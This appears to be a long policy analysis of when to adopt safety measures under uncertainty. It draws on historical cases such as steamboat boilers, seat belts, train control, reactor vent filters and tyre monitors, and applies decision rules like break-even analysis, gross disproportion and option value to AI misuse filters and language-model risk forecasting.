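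The team tested the method by generating 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, fitting the trend to the ten riskiest questions in each test set. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close. But the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that.

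The direction of the error matters too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms or leads auditors to look in the wrong place. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the questions.

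Most of these results concern one specific harmful sentence, but real answers could give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any question would produce that word in more than half of its answers.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses related statistics to forecast the chance that at least one of many future questions will exceed a risk threshold. It makes the forecast from 30% of its 7,725 questions and checks it on the other 70%. Forecasting for little more than twice as many questions is an easier test of extrapolation than a hundredfold increase. The 7,725 questions also come from only 309 originals, with 25 paraphrases of each.

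Extrapolation helps when real use is much larger than the test, but not when it is a different kind of use. Jones and colleagues drew their test questions and later questions from the same source, and did not study attackers who change tactics after seeing how a model responds.

A limited release avoids much of this mismatch because the tests are real uses. If full release would mean a million uses a day, giving the model to 1% of users provides about 10,000 real trials a day. After 30 days without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, or ten failures a day at full release. The early users may not be typical, however, and the developer has to notice failures when they happen. Failures during the trial can also do real harm. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the trial would be expected to produce three, which may be acceptable if the failure is a wrongly deleted file but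 not if it is help with a biological weapon.

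## Why some safety features were adopted early and others late

When a safety measure is adopted depends on more than the evidence for it. By 1836, American engineers had shown how steamboat boilers burst and how to test them, but Congress did not require proper tests until 1852. Volvo fitted the three-point seat belt in 1959, eight years before anyone published a large study of how well it worked.

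### Steamboat boilers

High-pressure steam engines made American riverboats fast, and from the 1810s their boilers sometimes exploded. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a society of engineers and manufacturers in Philadelphia, set up a committee to find out why. The US Treasury helped pay for the experiments with what historians often describe as the federal government's first grant for technical research.

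Some engineers at the time thought that water touching red-hot metal broke down and released hydrogen, which then exploded. Others believed that a slow rise in pressure could only tear a boiler open, so a violent explosion had to have some other cause. The committee found no explosive gas, and burst metal cylinders violently just by raising the pressure gradually. It also measured how iron weakens when it gets too hot. Its 1836 report came with a draft law requiring inspectors to test every boiler with pressurised water twice a year.

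Congress acted two years later, after all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed about 150 people. The law it passed that July left out the pressure test. Inspectors had to certify that boilers were safe, but the law did not define "safe". District judges, who knew little about steam engines, chose the inspectors, and most people who did understand the engines were disqualified because they had a financial interest in building them. The law also required courts to presume negligence whenever a boiler burst, but the explosions continued.

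In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River after racing another boat, and at least 70 people died. A much stricter law followed 33 days later. It specified what boilers could be made of, limited their pressure, required water-pressure tests, and made engineers and pilots pass an examination. Steamboats became safer, although enforcement still varied from place to place. In 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed well over a thousand people. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

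People knew enough about boilers in 1838 to regulate them, but many members of Congress doubted that the federal government should tell owners how to run private boats. It took another 14 years of deaths to change enough minds.

### The three-point seat belt

Swedish work on seat belts began when Vattenfall, the state power company, noticed in its accident statistics that employees' travel accidents had risen sharply between 1953 and 1954. It asked its vehicle suppliers for seat belts, but they feared that belts would make motorists think cars were dangerous. So two Vattenfall engineers designed their own belt, a single diagonal strap across the chest, and tested it by dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane.

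Volvo offered a diagonal belt in 1957 and began investigating crashes of its cars soon afterwards. The belt worked fairly well in most crashes, but people could slide out under it or be thrown from the car if a door opened. Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on aircraft ejection seats, added a strap across the hips and a low fixing point beside the seat. Volvo Cars says that its president also wanted a better belt because the diagonal belt's shortcomings had contributed to a relative's death in a crash. The company made the patent available to other carmakers.

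The case for the new belt in 1959 was based on crash tests, individual accidents and knowledge of which parts of the body can bear a large force. Volvo made the belt standard in Sweden ten years before the law required it (Bohlin, 1981, *Refinements of Restraint System Design*). Statistical evidence came after Volvo's decision but before the legal requirement. *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (Bohlin, 1967) covered 37,511 people in the front seats of Volvos. Some people without belts died even at low speeds, but nobody wearing a belt died in a crash below 60 miles an hour.

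Bohlin may have overestimated the benefit of belts, because he was evaluating his own invention and people who wear belts may also drive more carefully. Kahane writes that American estimates fell as researchers adjusted for the severity of crashes. A mid-1970s study suggested that lap-and-shoulder belts might prevent close to 60% of deaths among people who wore them, but by 1984 NHTSA's best estimate was 40–50%. Volvo's early confidence was still justified, since belts are cheap and well worth their price even if they prevent only 40% of those deaths.

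Bohlin (1977) writes in *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* that the 1967 study played a decisive part in keeping the American requirement for shoulder belts and in Australia's decision to make wearing them compulsory. But people in the study had used only 26% of the available belts. If belts prevent 45% of deaths when worn, and wearers are otherwise like everyone else, 26% use prevents about 12% of deaths and 90% use prevents about 40%. Belt use in Sweden passed 90% in 1975, when wearing a belt in the front seat became compulsory. Use in the United States was still 11% around 1980. It rose fastest between 1984 and 1987, when 29 states passed laws requiring it, and reached 86% in 2012.

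Acting early could also mean adopting a flawed design. The diagonal belt was the most common type in Sweden and much of Europe until the mid-1960s, although Volvo had found its weaknesses by 1959. Some three-point belts that competed with Volvo's had a buckle that let the lap strap ride up, and researchers linked these belts to serious abdominal injuries. Volvo did better because it kept investigating crashes after fitting a belt.

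### Automatic train braking

Positive train control brakes a train automatically if its driver misses a red signal, goes too fast or enters a stretch of track without permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) traces American interest in automatic braking to 1906. By 1947, railways had simpler devices on more than 14,000 miles of track that braked after a missed signal or enforced speed limits. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, first recommended a study of automatic control in 1970 and put the technology on its first list of most wanted improvements in 1990.

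The Federal Railroad Administration, which makes the rules, thought positive train control was too expensive. Zeta-Tech Associates' *Quantification of the Business Benefits of Positive Train Control* (2004) summarises the work of an official committee of railways, unions, suppliers and regulators. The committee found nearly 1,000 accidents over 12 years that the system could have prevented, worked out how much preventing each one would have saved, and concluded that safety alone did not justify the cost.

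Congress then asked whether railways would gain in other ways. Dispatchers who knew exactly where every train was could move freight faster and save fuel. Zeta-Tech estimated these benefits at $0.9–2.1 billion a year for a basic system. Its figures for an advanced system, which would let trains run closer together, add up to $2.2–3.8 billion a year. It cautioned that railways could get some of the same gains by other means. In 2004 the Federal Railroad Administration told Congress that the costs still exceeded the direct safety benefits, but that the system should become more affordable.

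On 12 September 2008, a commuter train at Chatsworth in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Investigators believed that the commuter train's driver had been texting. Congress had been considering a mandate since 2007, partly because a 2005 collision had released chlorine gas and killed nine people. The mandate became law 34 days after Chatsworth.

The collision had added very little to the evidence. Valued at $14.2 million per life, the 25 deaths amount to $355 million, about 2.5% of the $14 billion the regulator later expected the system to cost. About 95% of people who die on American railways are trespassers or people at road crossings, whom the system does not protect. In the ten years to February 2016, 75 passengers and 181 railway workers died. Preventing all of those deaths would have been worth $3.6 billion, and collisions and derailments caused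 only some of them. When the regulator wrote the detailed rule in 2010, it estimated that the costs over 20 years would be about 20 times the safety benefits.

One can still defend the mandate as protection against a rare catastrophe. A chlorine leak in a large city could kill far more than nine people, and a dozen years of accident records may not include the worst case. But a collision that killed 25 commuters does little to support this argument.

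Railways missed the original 2015 deadline, and Congress extended it to 2018, with up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, that the system was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. No railway had been installing the more expansive system that would also have increased capacity and saved fuel. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to deadline pressure and the extra cost.

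### Filters for a reactor's emergency vent

The containment is the sealed structure around a nuclear reactor. In a meltdown, steam and gas can build up inside until the containment breaks, so operators may have to let some out. A filtered vent sends the gas through gravel, sand or water, which traps most of the radioactive particles.

Risk assessments in the 1970s had already found that pressure could break a reactor's containment and cause a large release. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a Swedish government commission examined reactor safety, and Swedish authorities and reactor owners studied filters together. By 1985, the Barsebäck plant, about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, had a filter made from a tower filled with gravel. Sweden's other plants had filters by the end of the decade. To keep land habitable, Sweden limited how much radioactive caesium could escape in a severe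 accident, without requiring anyone to show that each filter's expected benefit exceeded its cost.

Japanese reactors had no filters on their containment vents when the tsunami struck Fukushima in 2011. Filters might not have prevented the contamination, because much of the radioactive material escaped through leaks in the overheated containments and would have bypassed them. Without electricity, operators also struggled to open the vents.

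In November 2012, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended filters for 31 American reactors with containments similar to those at Fukushima, at an estimated cost of roughly $16 million per reactor. Their cost-benefit calculation did not justify the expense, but they argued that an extra layer of protection was worthwhile when so much was uncertain. In March 2013 the commissioners decided not to require filters. They ordered vents that would work during a meltdown and asked for more study of other ways to limit a release of radioactive material.

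A rough calculation shows why people could disagree about whether a filter was worth buying. Suppose a reactor will run for another 25 years and has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a meltdown each year. The total chance is about 1 in 2,000, so a $16 million filter is worth buying if it would avert at least $32 billion of harm in a meltdown. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that compensation and clean-up outside the Fukushima plant would cost more than $100 billion, so a filter that averted a third of such damage would meet that threshold. If the chance of a meltdown were ten times lower, the filter would have to avert $320 billion of harm and would not be worth buying.

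Sweden has never had to use its filters, and no American reactor has melted down since the NRC's decision, so neither country's experience can show which chose better.

### Tyre pressure monitors

People who wait for a failure get evidence that something is wrong, but they can still choose a poor remedy. In the late 1990s, the tread began to come off Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers, and some of the vehicles rolled over. *Don't TREAD on Anyone?* (Mulholland, 2025) recounts that an insurance company employee reported the pattern to NHTSA in 1999, but the agency did not act. By September 2000 there were 2,200 complaints, involving 103 deaths.

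Much of the discussion in Congress was about tyre pressure, because Ford recommended a lower pressure than the one used to test the tyres. That autumn Congress passed a law ordering NHTSA to require a warning device for under-inflated tyres. In 2002 NHTSA forecast a net benefit of $442–480 million a year. By 2005 it had added maintenance costs and lowered its estimate of lives saved, and it forecast a net loss of $226–915 million. It required the monitors anyway because Congress had ordered it to. Consumer groups had also won a lawsuit that ruled out a cheaper design, which could not detect when all four tyres lost pressure together. The makers of the more expensive sensors had argued for the same outcome.

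The monitors do make drivers look after their tyres, but they may not save many lives. Kahane reports that vehicles from 2004–07 with sensors in the wheels were 56% less likely to have a severely under-inflated tyre than similar vehicles without monitors. Mulholland compared deaths in car models before and after they received monitors, and found that the device was associated with 11 fewer deaths a year from tyre failure. If each life is valued at $3.5 million, the figure NHTSA used in 2005, the monitors produce a net loss of between $752 million and $2.9 billion a year, depending on the costs included.

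That estimate probably leaves out some benefits. Soft tyres also lengthen stopping distances and make a car harder to steer, and the estimate includes no injuries. If we credit the monitors with the whole fall in deaths when models changed, they saved 663 lives a year, and the result ranges from a loss of $667 million to a gain of $1.5 billion. But this is certainly too generous. The 2002 Explorer, for example, gained a monitor in the same redesign that lowered it and lengthened its wheelbase.

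If each death prevented is valued at $3.5 million, the monitors would have to prevent about 226 deaths a year to justify even the lowest cost estimate. The Department of Transportation's current value of a life, roughly $8 million in 2001 prices, would lower that number to about 100. Mulholland's figure of 11 deaths is far below both, so the monitors were probably not worth their cost, though this is less certain than the headline loss implies. The same law also required stronger tyres and more thorough testing, which dealt with the tread problem more directly.

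### What the cases have in common

| Measure | Cost, and who paid | Deaths in public view | Technology | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler tests | Low; boat owners | Hundreds, in large explosions | Known by 1836 | Courts presumed negligence from 1838 |
| Three-point belt | Low; car buyers | Many, but a few at a time | A change to an existing belt | Little for carmakers in 1959 |
| Train control | $14 billion; railways, with some public money | Few, in occasional collisions | Had to work across different railways | Capped at $200 million per passenger accident |
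| Filtered vents | About $16 million a reactor in the US; plant owners | None from meltdowns in Sweden or the US | Available by 1985 | Capped by law |
| Tyre monitors | $0.8–3.0 billion a year; car buyers | 103 linked to the tyres by September 2000 | On sale since the 1980s | Many lawsuits against Ford and Firestone |

Cost explains less about when safety features were adopted than one might expect. Boiler tests were adopted late even though they were cheap, like seat belts, which were adopted early. Tyre-pressure monitors were expensive, yet nearly every new American car had them within eight years of the Firestone recall.

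It seems to matter more whether one organisation can act alone and offer the benefit to its own customers. Volvo could fit seat belts without anyone else's agreement, and they protected the customers who paid for them. Commuter railways could not adopt train control alone, because they often shared track with freight trains that also needed the equipment. The cost of equipping those freight locomotives was reportedly one reason the line at Chatsworth had no automatic braking. Plant owners pay for filtered vents, but much of the benefit goes to people who live nearby or, in Barsebäck's case, across the water in Denmark. Governments usually have to require such measures.

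Visible deaths had the clearest effect on when safety features were adopted. The American laws on boilers, train control and tyres all followed within months of a disaster or a scandal. Ordinary car crashes killed far more people, but only one or two at a time, and they rarely made national news. Vattenfall noticed them because it counted its own employees' accidents. Deaths that make the news lead to laws quickly, but they don't reliably show which law would save the most lives.

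Liability explains the timing less well. Caps on compensation probably weakened the incentive to install train control, since railways would not have to pay for the worst accidents in full. But American courts only began holding carmakers responsible for making crashes survivable in the late 1960s, so fear of lawsuits cannot explain Volvo's decision. The presumption of negligence in the 1838 boiler law also failed to stop the explosions, since boat owners who did not expect an explosion had little reason to worry about who would pay for one.

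Some features could not be adopted earlier because the technology was not ready. Mulholland notes that the campaigner Ralph Nader wanted tyre pressure monitors in the 1960s, before a practical one existed. But five cases are too few to separate these influences, particularly when several of them changed together.

### Would acting earlier have been better?

The boiler and seat belt cases suggest that it is better to act early, and accident investigations often point the same way. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that before disasters including Chernobyl, Bhopal and the space shuttle *Challenger*, people knew about the hazards but organisations failed to act on them. They want AI developers to learn from this record.

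These cases are all disasters, so they don't show how often warnings come true. Suppose engineers in an industry issue 1,000 serious warnings, ten of which come true, and no disaster happens without a warning. Someone who studies the ten disasters will find an ignored warning every time, but a manager who receives a warning faces only a 1% chance of disaster. Acting on all 1,000 warnings might still be right if each precaution is cheap enough, but one cannot tell from the disasters alone.

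Kroll and colleagues also list organisational causes, such as constant rush and a culture in which nobody wants to hear bad news. They say these conditions are widespread in information technology. If so, most organisations that have them do not suffer a catastrophe, and finding them after an accident does not show how much they raised the risk. To measure that, researchers would have to compare organisations that had accidents with similar ones that did not.

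Histories of safety also leave out most of the warnings that were wrong. For example, the theory that hydrogen caused boiler explosions was wrong, and anyone who acted on it early would have guarded against a gas that was not present. Histories that cover only disasters omit the cases in which someone acted on a warning in time. These omissions make warnings look more reliable than they were, and make organisations look worse at heeding them.

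Knowing the outcome of an event distorts people's judgement of it, even when they have all the facts. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not learn what had happened, and each of the other four groups read that a different outcome had occurred.

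| Outcome | Average probability without knowing the result | Average probability when told this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

All the groups had the same facts about the war, yet people judged an outcome much more likely if they thought it had happened. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the result, or as others who didn't know it would have. Their answers still leaned towards the result they had read. They did not seem to notice how much it had influenced them, so asking an accident investigator to ignore the outcome may not help much.

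This hindsight bias can easily reverse a verdict on a safety measure. If knowing that an accident happened raises a reviewer's estimate of how likely it was from 12% to 27%, the apparent benefit of preventing it more than doubles. A measure that was not worth adopting on the earlier estimate can then look so clearly worthwhile that rejecting it seems negligent.

Documents written before the outcome offer some protection against hindsight. The Franklin Institute's report and draft law show that Congress could have required pressure tests in 1838, and we can see that the law it passed was weak without knowing about later explosions. The official analyses of train control weaken the case that the railways' delay was plainly wrong, because they already included nearly 1,000 preventable accidents, and Chatsworth was one more of the same kind.

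## Decision rules for spending on safety when the benefit is unknown

The American railway regulator could estimate that train control would cost about 20 times what it saved. For many safety measures, nobody can calculate such a ratio because a number it depends on is unknown. Officials and companies still have to decide, and they use several rules. The rules require different amounts of information and put the burden of proof on different parties, so they can lead to different decisions about the same measure.

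### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis takes the number nobody knows and works out how large it would have to be. The AI filter's expected benefit equals its cost when

p = C / (e × H) = $50 million / (0.6 × $100 billion) ≈ 0.083%

The company only has to decide whether the chance of an attack is above or below 0.083% a year, or about once in 1,200 years, without estimating it exactly. If all the credible estimates lie between 0.2% and 2%, the filter is worth buying, and the experts don't have to agree on a number. If the estimates run from 0.01% to 1%, the threshold falls within the range, so the analysis shows where the experts disagree but doesn't settle whether to buy the filter.

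The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration used this method in 2016 for a rule on the minimum training of new truck and bus drivers. Almost everyone involved expected training to prevent crashes, and some companies already provided it voluntarily. But as Aiken and Brumbaugh explain, the agency couldn't measure the effect. The available data came from small samples without control groups, and couldn't separate the effect of training from the effects of a driver's age and experience. The data on fuel and repairs were better, probably because companies pay those costs directly, whereas crashes are rare and insurers usually pay for them. The agency therefore counted the savings on fuel and repairs, then calculated that, in its central case, training would have to reduce crashes by 3.61% to cover the remaining cost.

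A low threshold makes a measure more plausible, but it isn't evidence that the measure will reach it. The training would have to prevent only 3.61% of crashes, which looks modest, but even a measure that does well in trials can end up preventing few crashes. Trials of the third brake lamp pointed to a 35% reduction in rear impacts, and the long-run reduction was only about 4%.

The threshold also depends on the analyst's other estimates. If the filter prevents only 30% of the harm, the required probability doubles to 0.17%. If instead an attack would do $300 billion of damage, it falls to 0.028%. Uncertain costs also make the threshold uncertain. Aiken and Brumbaugh think break-even analysis provides little insight into safety management systems, whose full cost nobody can know in advance. If the filter could cost from $20 million to $200 million a year, including the cost of turning away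 legitimate researchers, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.033% to 0.33%.

### Gross disproportion

British law favours safety when costs and benefits are close. The leading case began when part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been too expensive. Edwards's widow took her claim to the Court of Appeal, which ruled in 1949 that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. The owner can refuse a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

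British employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, explains that this means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Inspectors usually compare a workplace with recognised good practice. There may be none for a new technology, so its owner has to compare the risk with the cost directly.

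HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and hurt another 300 less badly. At 2003 values, which put a death at about £1.3 million, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. HSE thinks spending more than ten times the benefit is unlikely to be reasonable here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

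The inputs to this calculation can be wrong by a factor of three or more. HSE is therefore not convinced when a company refuses a measure whose cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor, unless the company has already used pessimistic figures. With a margin of three, the company in the example could make a convincing case for refusing only if the measure cost more than roughly £280,000, or 30 times the estimated benefit. Under this rule, a British railway might not have been able to justify refusing the American train control system, which cost 20 times its safety benefits.

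The rule would also have changed the argument about filtered vents. With the rough figures used earlier, a factor of 10 lowers the harm that a filter must avert in a meltdown from $32 billion to $3.2 billion. If meltdowns are ten times less likely, it lowers that threshold from $320 billion to $32 billion. A filter that averted a third of the damage from an accident like Fukushima would meet the lowered threshold in either case.

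HSE believes the factor should rise with the size of the risk. An error in the estimate leads to more deaths when the risk is large, and society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. But HSE has no formula for the factor, so people can dispute a number that can change the answer tenfold. HSE also notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for rare, severe events, so the factor matters most for the risks that analysts understand least. Because the factor only multiplies an existing estimate, it adds nothing for hazards that no one has estimated, and HSE does not expect companies to consider hazards that they could not reasonably have foreseen.

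When several options pass the test, the owner must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is nearly as safe and much cheaper. Critics say this kind of reasoning has gone too far in the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) reports that the factor there runs from 10, for an installation that only just meets the regulator's basic safety level, down to 1, for an installation that meets its more demanding objective. The taskforce thinks the rule sometimes works as a ratchet, forcing risks ever lower for negligible benefit. While British regulators were assessing one reactor design, its developers added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

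However, a benefit that small would probably fail the test even with a factor of 10, so the air filters are poor evidence against the factor. The taskforce's other findings explain the filters better. Most companies never quantify the costs and rely on qualitative arguments, and they often add a precaution because they expect that to be less work than arguing with the regulator. A company that did the calculation could refuse precautions more often under the existing rule.

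The taskforce also found the case law inconsistent. Lord Mance, in a Supreme Court judgment, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". The taskforce recommended a proportionality test that would consider whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity. In March 2026 the UK government promised legislation to clarify proportionality, after a summer consultation meant to ensure that the change would not reduce protection. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations. Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

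### New requirements for existing nuclear plants

American nuclear law puts the burden of proof on the regulator when it orders a backfit. A backfit is a change to an approved plant, its design or its procedures that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposes because of a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. The regulation, eCFR's *Backfitting*, normally requires the NRC to show that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

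When nobody can estimate a safety measure's benefit, the decision may depend on who has the burden of proof, so two countries with the same uncertain evidence could reach opposite decisions. In Britain, a plant's owner has to adopt a measure unless they can show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, a default that resembles some versions of the precautionary principle. In the United States, the regulator can't require a measure without showing that the benefit is substantial and worth the cost.

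Requiring a substantial increase in safety can rule out changes worth far more than they cost. A $10,000 change that prevented $100,000 of expected harm might still be too small to qualify. There is a case for the requirement, since every change takes up engineers' and inspectors' time and may introduce a new fault. At Fermi 1, a metal liner added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Under the regulation, the NRC should consider the effect of added complexity.

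But the cost test does not apply if the NRC finds that a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. The NRC must then require the change, and cost can only influence how the plant achieves that level of protection. (Changes that bring a plant into line with existing requirements are also exempt.) If the commissioners had decided in 2013 that adequate protection required filtered vents, the cost of $16 million per reactor would not have been a reason to reject them.

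The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) backfit regulation sets a minimum level of safety that does not depend on an uncertain estimate of benefits. It also shifts the argument from those estimates to what counts as "adequate" protection. The regulation gives no figure for this level, and the NRC may define or redefine it. People therefore have a reason to present an expensive measure as essential if they want it and as an improvement if they oppose it.

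The NRC is now trying to leave less to judgement. In July 2026 it proposed narrowing the grounds on which it can order changes to an approved reactor design, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. It also proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and relying more on numerical limits. Officials argued that the requirement had led to excessive caution at very low doses. Fixed limits are more predictable, but they give a plant no reason to take cheap extra precautions once its doses are below them.

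### Waiting in order to learn

All the rules so far assume a choice between acting now and not acting, but sometimes people can wait and find out more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) showed that when one option can't be undone, a calculation based only on the average outcomes expected today is biased towards that option, because it ignores what people could do with better information later. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

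A hypothetical project has a 20% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 40 units of value. Giving it up for good would mean losing 10 units of benefits. Pausing it for research would mean losing 3 units, but the research would reveal whether the danger was real, and the developer would then give up the project only if it was.

| Choice | Cost if the danger is real (20%) | Cost if it is not (80%) | Expected cost |
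|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Give up for good | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pause, then decide | 13 | 3 | 5 |

Someone who considered only the first two options would go ahead, with an expected loss of 8. Pausing has an expected loss of 5, because it avoids the loss of 40 while keeping the project in the four cases out of five where it is safe.

The whole advantage comes from what the developer learns. After a pause that teaches nothing, the developer faces the same choice as before and has spent 3, so the expected cost is 3 + 8 = 11, which is worse than giving up. If the pause has a probability s of settling the question, its expected cost is

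3 + 2s + 8(1 − s) = 11 − 6s

This is below 8 only when s is more than one half. Anyone who proposes a pause on these terms should therefore be able to name the research that would happen during it and give some reason to think the research would succeed.

The advantage also depends on the loss being irreversible. If the developer could go ahead, notice the danger after losing 5, and withdraw at a further loss of 10, the expected loss from going ahead would be 0.2 × 15 = 3. The developer would then lose less by learning about the technology through use than by pausing.

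*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models AI regulation using similar reasoning. The regulator first either approves a system or requires a trial with a set number of users, then decides whether to allow full release or withdraw it. In the model, this works better than taxing developers for the harm they cause, because developers who are more optimistic than the public will expect a smaller tax bill, and the regulator cannot observe their expectations.

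The more users the trial has, the more likely it is to produce information, up to a size at which it is certain to do so. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that withdrawing a system ends its effects. That is reasonable for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Any trial that could reveal a danger in an open-weight model therefore has to come before release.

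A trial can also be too short to reveal the danger. The company would learn almost nothing about its biology model from a year without an attack, so it would learn more from an experiment that tests whether novices get further with the model's help than without it.

### Choosing for many scenarios at once

Another approach, robust decision making, does not depend on finding the correct probability. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it for problems on which experts can't agree. Analysts run each option through many scenarios and look for one that does acceptably in most of them, even if it is not the best in any. They can compare options by regret, which is how much worse an option does than the best one available in the same scenario.

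The company in the filter example might also have the option of a simpler filter, which costs $15 million a year and prevents 40% of the expected harm. The table adds each filter's cost to the expected harm that remains, in millions of dollars a year:

| Annual chance of an attack | No filter | Simple filter | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 21 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 75 | 90 |
| 0.3% | 300 | 195 | 170 |
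| Largest regret | 130 | 25 | 44 |

The simple filter is never more than $25 million worse than the best option, so it is the robust choice. The company can choose it without deciding which of the three probabilities is right.

The decision-maker still has to choose which probabilities to include. If someone adds a scenario with a 1% chance of an attack, the simple filter costs $615 million and the full filter $450 million. The simple filter's largest regret rises to $165 million, and the full filter becomes the robust choice. One extreme scenario can decide the result, so whoever draws up the list has a lot of influence.

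Supporters of the method can reply that it shows which disagreements matter. Here the full filter has the smaller maximum regret only if chances above about 0.4% a year are credible, so the experts don't need to argue about whether the true figure is 0.05% or 0.1%. This is useful, but they still have a threshold to argue about, as they did with break-even analysis.

### The filters under each rule

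The rules disagree about which filter to install, and the disagreement grows as the chance of an attack falls.

| Rule | 0.1% a year | 0.05% a year | 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even | Either filter | Simple filter | Neither |
| Highest expected value | Simple filter | Simple filter | Neither |
| Gross disproportion, with a factor of 10 | Full filter | Full filter | Full filter |
| Backfit rule, if the increase in protection is substantial | Either filter | Simple filter | Neither |
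| Smallest regret over the three original scenarios | Simple filter | Simple filter | Simple filter |

At 0.1%, both filters pass a break-even test, but the full filter costs $35 million more than the simple one and prevents only $20 million more harm. Break-even analysis compares a measure with doing nothing, so an expensive measure can pass even when a cheaper one would be better value. The backfit rule's cost test has the same limitation if the regulator proposes only one change.

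The British rule requires the full filter in all three columns. At 0.01%, the filter would cost $50 million and prevent $6 million of expected harm. That is a cost-to-benefit ratio of about 8 to 1, within the limit of 10. A critic could reasonably object that the other $44 million would do more good elsewhere. The best defence is that 0.01% is a guess, and if the true chance were ten times higher, the filter would be worth its cost. If the limit were 3 instead of 10, the rule would require the full filter only if the chance was at least 0.028%.

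An American-style regulator could decide without the table. If it found that people were not adequately protected against an attack of this size, it would have to require whatever achieved adequate protection, whichever of the three probabilities was correct. It would then use the company's cost figures only to choose between filters that were both good enough.

Option value favours installing a filter while the research continues, because the company can switch it off later but can't undo an attack that happens while it waits. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%, it averages 0.1%, and the simple filter has an expected value of $25 million in the first year. If research then shows that the chance is 0.01%, the company can stop paying for the filter. The case for waiting would be stronger if most of the cost were for equipment that the company could not resell.

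## How much evidence of harm should be required before acting

The precautionary principle is about how much evidence of a danger people should need before they act on it. This question comes before break-even analysis and the other rules for spending on safety, which start from a danger that somebody already takes seriously. The principle holds that lack of proof of harm is not by itself a reason to delay protection. Its many versions require different amounts of evidence and different actions.

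The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under this principle, when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off cost-effective protection. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls versions like this weak because they rule out only one argument for doing nothing. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists adopted one such version in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration.

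The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein cites, distinguishes four versions. They would treat an AI model that might help someone build a biological weapon very differently:

| Version | General rule | Applied to the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty does not prevent regulation | The regulator may require a filter without proof that anyone would misuse the model |
| Margin of safety | Stay below the level at which harm is known or predicted | The company must hold back abilities somewhat weaker than those its tests found dangerous |
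| Best available technology | Use the best protection, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | The company must install the best filter there is |
| Prohibition | Do not proceed, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | The company may not release the model |

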